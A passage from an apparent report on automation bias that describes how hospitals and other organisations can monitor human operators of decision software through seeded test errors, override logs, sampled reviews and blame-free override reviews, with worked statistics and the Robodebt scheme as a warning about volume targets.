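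TechDispatch also rejects the assumption that human oversight can make up for a defective system. If a test shows that tired operators miss many of a system's errors, the first remedy should be to make the system produce fewer errors.

### Seeding errors in everyday use

Monitoring has to continue after launch, because staff get used to a system and managers change the workload. The organisation can monitor operators with seeded errors, which are wrong recommendations it inserts to see whether they catch them. Airport security software similarly adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage, then notifies the screener that it was a test.

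Seeding errors solves a problem that Laux and Ruschemeier raise about proving automation bias. One bad decision is rarely enough to show bias, and often nobody knows for certain what the right decision was. With seeded errors, the organisation knows the right answer and can collect many cases.

In a hospital, the software must intercept a seeded dose before it can reach a patient. If the nurse accepts the dose, the screen should immediately show that it was a test and give the correct dose. The screen should also identify the test if the nurse rejects the dose, because otherwise nurses might assume that a real fault was another test and not report it. The hospital should not seed errors in emergencies, so this method cannot show how well staff catch errors when they are most hurried.

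Suppose a hospital makes 30,000 dose recommendations a month and seeds an error in one of every 1,000. It collects 360 results in a year, or 30 for each hour of a 12-hour shift if they are evenly spread. If nurses catch 80% of the errors in the second hour and 60% in the tenth, the difference could still be due to chance. The same difference between the first four hours and the last four, with 120 cases in each period, would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The hospital would then have evidence on whether clinicians catch fewer wrong recommendations late in a shift, a question that simulator studies have not answered.

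The results probably overstate how many real errors staff catch, because people who have seen a system fail tend to check it more, and seeding makes failures more common. If the seeding is permanent, some of this extra checking is a benefit. Seeded errors that are too easy to spot distort the results more seriously. Almost any nurse will notice a dose a hundred times too high, so the hospital should copy real past errors, such as a dose based on an old weight.

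### Reading the override log

A log of overrides costs less than seeding and covers emergencies. It should record the time, the hour of the operator's shift, the workload (for example, the number of patients and recent alarms), the recommendation, how long it was on screen and what the operator did instead.

A fall in overrides towards the end of a shift could mean that tired staff have stopped checking, that the night's recommendations were simpler, or that staff had already corrected the old weights that caused most of the errors. The hospital can compare similar recommendations at different hours, or nurses who start their shifts at different times, to separate the effect of fatigue from that of the time of night.

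Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could look at how long decisions take for signs of inattention. If checking a dose takes about five seconds and a nurse accepts one in half a second, the nurse almost certainly did not check it on that screen. A long delay is harder to interpret, because the nurse may have been checking the dose or answering the phone.

The log's main limitation is that wrong advice nobody noticed looks the same as right advice that someone accepted. The hospital can estimate how often staff miss wrong advice by having experts review a random sample of accepted recommendations. Suppose staff correctly override 60 wrong recommendations in a month and accept 10,000 others. Reviewers check 300 of the accepted ones and find that three, or 1%, were wrong. That suggests staff missed about 100 errors and caught 60 out of 160, or 38%.

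The sample contains only three errors, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 74%. The hospital could combine several months of data, or review more of the recommendations that staff accepted unusually fast.

### Reviewing overrides without blame

Staff will hide or avoid overrides if needless ones count against them. Punishing needless stops also makes operators wait for stronger evidence before they act, just as a burdensome restart does. A review should therefore begin with what the operator could see at the time and what made the decision difficult. It should cover missed errors and successful overrides as well as needless ones, and someone outside the operator's line of management should lead it.

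Suppose a nurse stopped the blood-pressure controller at 5 a.m. although it was working correctly. Reviewers might find that the cuff and the controller's sensor had disagreed for a minute because the patient had moved. The remedy could be a prompt to repeat the cuff reading. Reprimanding the nurse would leave the confusing display in place and make the next nurse slower to stop a controller that had failed.

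Any of these measures can lose its value when managers turn it into a target:

| Measure | How people could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Override harmless recommendations, or stop overriding | Report wrong advice followed and right advice rejected separately |
| Seeded errors caught | Choose easy errors, or warn colleagues | Copy real errors and vary their timing |
| Time before accepting | Leave the screen open and then click | Compare it with the data the operator opened |
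| Data opened | Open every page without reading | Check whether the operator catches seeded errors |
| Needless overrides | Record them as technical faults | Keep the review separate from staff appraisals |

Targets for speed can do even more damage. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, from 2016 to 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. According to TechDispatch, many employees processed the notices without proper review because internal policies and performance targets rewarded volume over accuracy. A hospital that measures how many recommendations its nurses clear per hour should expect similarly poor review, especially near the end of a night shift.
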